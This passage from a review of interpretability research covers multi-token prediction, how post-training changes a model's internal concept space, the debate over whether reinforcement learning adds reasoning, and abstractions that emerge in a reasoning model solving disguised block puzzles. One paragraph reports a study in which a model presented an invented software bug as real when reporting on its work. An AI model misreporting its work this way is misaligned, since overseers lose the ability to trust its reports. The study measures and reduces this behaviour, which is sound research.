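Fairly regular automata helped most when the model next trained on code, and more complex ones when it next trained on web text. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, different kinds of artificial data likewise improved different reasoning skills. There may be no single kind of training data that makes models better at reasoning in general. Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues later trained all their models on text, so neither study shows how well a model could reason without training on language.

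### Predicting several tokens at once

The data can also stay the same while the objective changes. In multi-token prediction, a model has to predict several future tokens from each position. For K tokens, the penalty at position n is:

penalty = −log p₁(token n+1) − log p₂(token n+2) − … − log p_K(token n+K)

During training, extra layers predict tokens beyond the next one. These layers are removed afterwards, so the model still generates one token at a time. This might encourage abstraction, because training adds pressure to represent two histories in the same way when they lead to the same later token.

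Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that training models to predict more than one token ahead helps produce abstractions, but also has a drawback. They trained small transformers to find routes through networks of 100 points, then compared the models' vectors at positions where the next token differed but the one after it was the same. On a random network, the average similarity of these vectors was 0.05 with next-token prediction and 0.23 with two-token prediction, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

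A simple example they constructed shows the drawback of predicting more than one point ahead. The training data contain two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. A model that predicts only the next point learns to go from A to C. A model that also predicts the point after that learns that both C and D lead to E. When it starts at A and has to predict E, training strengthens the correct link from A to C but also a false link from A to D, which appears in no route in the data.

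The larger networks showed the same pattern. Moving from one-token to four-token prediction raised the average probability of such a shortcut about fourfold on the random network, though it remained tiny. The total probability of legal moves fell from 0.995 to 0.985. If these figures applied at every step and the model sampled its moves from those probabilities, the chance of 20 legal moves in a row would fall from about 90 to 74 percent.

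Zhong and colleagues therefore added a constraint. When the model predicts several steps ahead, it must produce a vector close to the one it computes at that point after reading the correct intermediate tokens. Another loss term keeps the predicted vector close to the input vector for the correct token. They tested this on the Manhattan taxi routes of Vafa and colleagues.

| Measure | Next token only | Eight tokens | Eight tokens with the constraint |
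|---|---|---|---|
| Location that a probe can read | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Similarity of vectors for the same place and goal | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Score for treating the same place and goal alike | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Precision in telling different states apart | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 69% | 72% | 73% |

The last three measures are for evaluating the models' predictions, and a perfect map would score 1, or 100 percent, on each. Changing the objective made the internal representations considerably more similar but barely improved the predictions, so greater similarity is not enough to make a model's map reliable.

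These experiments involved only route-finding, where the correct state is known. In ordinary text, two passages can lead to the same word for unrelated reasons, and merging their representations might be harmful. The results show that the training objective affects which abstractions a model forms, but they don't show that predicting several tokens would make a language model better at reasoning.

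### What post-training changes in the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space already affected the computation in a base model, so it doesn't come only from learning to act as an assistant. They don't know when during pretraining it appears, whether it appears suddenly, or how it depends on a model's size.

Post-training changed what the J-space contained. In one example, a user says that they took the painkiller Tylenol and that the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is normal, or 8,000, which is dangerous. While the post-trained model was still processing the user's sentence, its readouts contained words such as "safe" for the normal dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. The base model's readouts at the same point contained words like "pain" and "now" for both doses.

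The two models gave similar replies, so the base model could evidently represent the danger too, but it did so later than the post-trained model. A base model has to predict what the user will write next, whereas a post-trained model only has to produce the assistant's reply, so it can start preparing that reply while it is still processing the user's message. The timing differed in the same way in nine conversations where a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help. Words of sympathy appeared in both models' readouts during the reply, but they were more prominent in the post-trained model's readouts during the user's message.

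Post-training also seems to add a representation of how the assistant should behave. When Gurnee and colleagues had the post-trained model play another character, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in its readouts just before it replied. These words never ranked highly in the base model's readouts on the same conversations. In another test, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that it chose an option it had earlier rejected, for instance on whether to favour animal welfare or cheaper food. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's readouts, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen for it.

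A further experiment shows that later training can change which concepts a model uses. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about principles such as honesty, not on how to continue the tasks. In one test, the model had to report on work that included an invented software bug. Dishonesty scores ranged from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, although no one asked the model to reflect during the test. Removing the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

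This fits the view that pretraining builds a general-purpose store for concepts and that post-training affects which concepts enter it and when. But the comparison doesn't prove that ordinary prose creates the store. A base model's training data can include chatbot conversations and solutions written by reasoning models, so the base model may already have learned from the output of post-trained models.

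### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however a model reaches them, it could in principle teach the model ways of reasoning that it never learned from text. It could also make the model more likely to use methods it already had. Much of the dispute depends on pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then:

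pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing many attempts can therefore reveal an ability that usually doesn't show in a single attempt.

Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. The reinforcement-trained models they examined did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added directions associated with particular kinds of reasoning step to base models' activations, which recovered much of a reasoning model's advantage without changing any parameters. They similarly suggested that base models can already reason and that further training teaches them when to do it.

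Researchers at Nvidia objected in 2025 that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They ran reinforcement learning for longer and on more varied problems, and their model solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

Success after many attempts is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have about a 23 percent chance of including the right one. A base model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. To show that the base model already had the ability, researchers need to check its reasoning as well as its answers.

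The two sides may also mean different things by "adding reasoning". A model that goes from solving a problem once in a hundred attempts to solving it almost every time may have learned no new steps, but it has become much better at choosing and combining steps it could already perform. That improvement matters for using representations flexibly, even if they all came from pretraining.

### Abstractions that improve as a model writes

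In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this difference by examining the internals of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. They gave it puzzles about rearranging a stack of blocks. There are four possible actions, such as picking up a block or putting it down, and the model has to plan a sequence that reaches a given arrangement.

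In a disguised version of the blocks puzzle, unrelated words replace all the usual terms. "Pick up" might become "attack", and one block being on another might become one block "craving" another. The rules stay the same, so a model that understands them should still solve the puzzle, but familiar associations with blocks no longer help.

| Model | Ordinary puzzles solved | Disguised puzzles solved |
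|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |

QwQ's score varied from 5 to 47 percent across 15 sets of disguised names. It scored lowest when the names suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. One set used random strings, and the model identified the puzzle from them, which suggests that its training data included a disguised version. Kharlapenko and colleagues excluded that set from their analysis of QwQ's representations.

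Successful solutions to the disguised puzzles usually ran to 15,000 or 20,000 tokens. To see how the model's representations changed over that length, the researchers averaged its vectors for each action at different points. They then subtracted the average for all the actions:

r(centred) = r(action) − average of r over all actions with the same set of names

This removes what the disguised actions have in common and leaves what distinguishes them. As the model wrote, its vectors for the same action under different names became more alike, until the change levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. "Attack", which meant "pick up" in one version, and the word that meant "pick up" in another were converging on a common representation, which was becoming an internal abstraction by the definition used here.

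The researchers then tested whether the model used it. They took vectors from later in successful solutions and mixed them into the model's activity between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens into other puzzles:

h(new) = ⅔h + ⅓v, rescaled to the original length of h

Here v is the refined vector for the action the model is currently processing. In the later layers, these vectors raised accuracy more than random ones, and vectors averaged across all the sets of names worked best. The average gains were modest, though accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points with some names. In the early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings of the words.

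In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the actions with the averaged ones. Accuracy was higher when each action received its own average than when they shuffled the averages among the actions. But the model still did reasonably well when every action received the same vector, so it must also have used other information, perhaps by attending to the rules in the prompt.

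Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the ability to form these representations. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran QwQ's base model on text that QwQ had written, its vectors for the actions converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. The base model could form the abstraction when given the right text, but it couldn't write that text itself. They conclude that reasoning models benefit from producing the long solutions in which these representations can develop.

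However, that text may explain much of the result, because if QwQ writes that an "attack" lifts a block off the table, the base model no longer has to discover this for itself. The researchers also tried inserting the refined vectors into the base model but saw no noticeable improvement, because the base model broke down over such long texts. They therefore showed that the base model forms the representations, but not that it can use them to solve puzzles.
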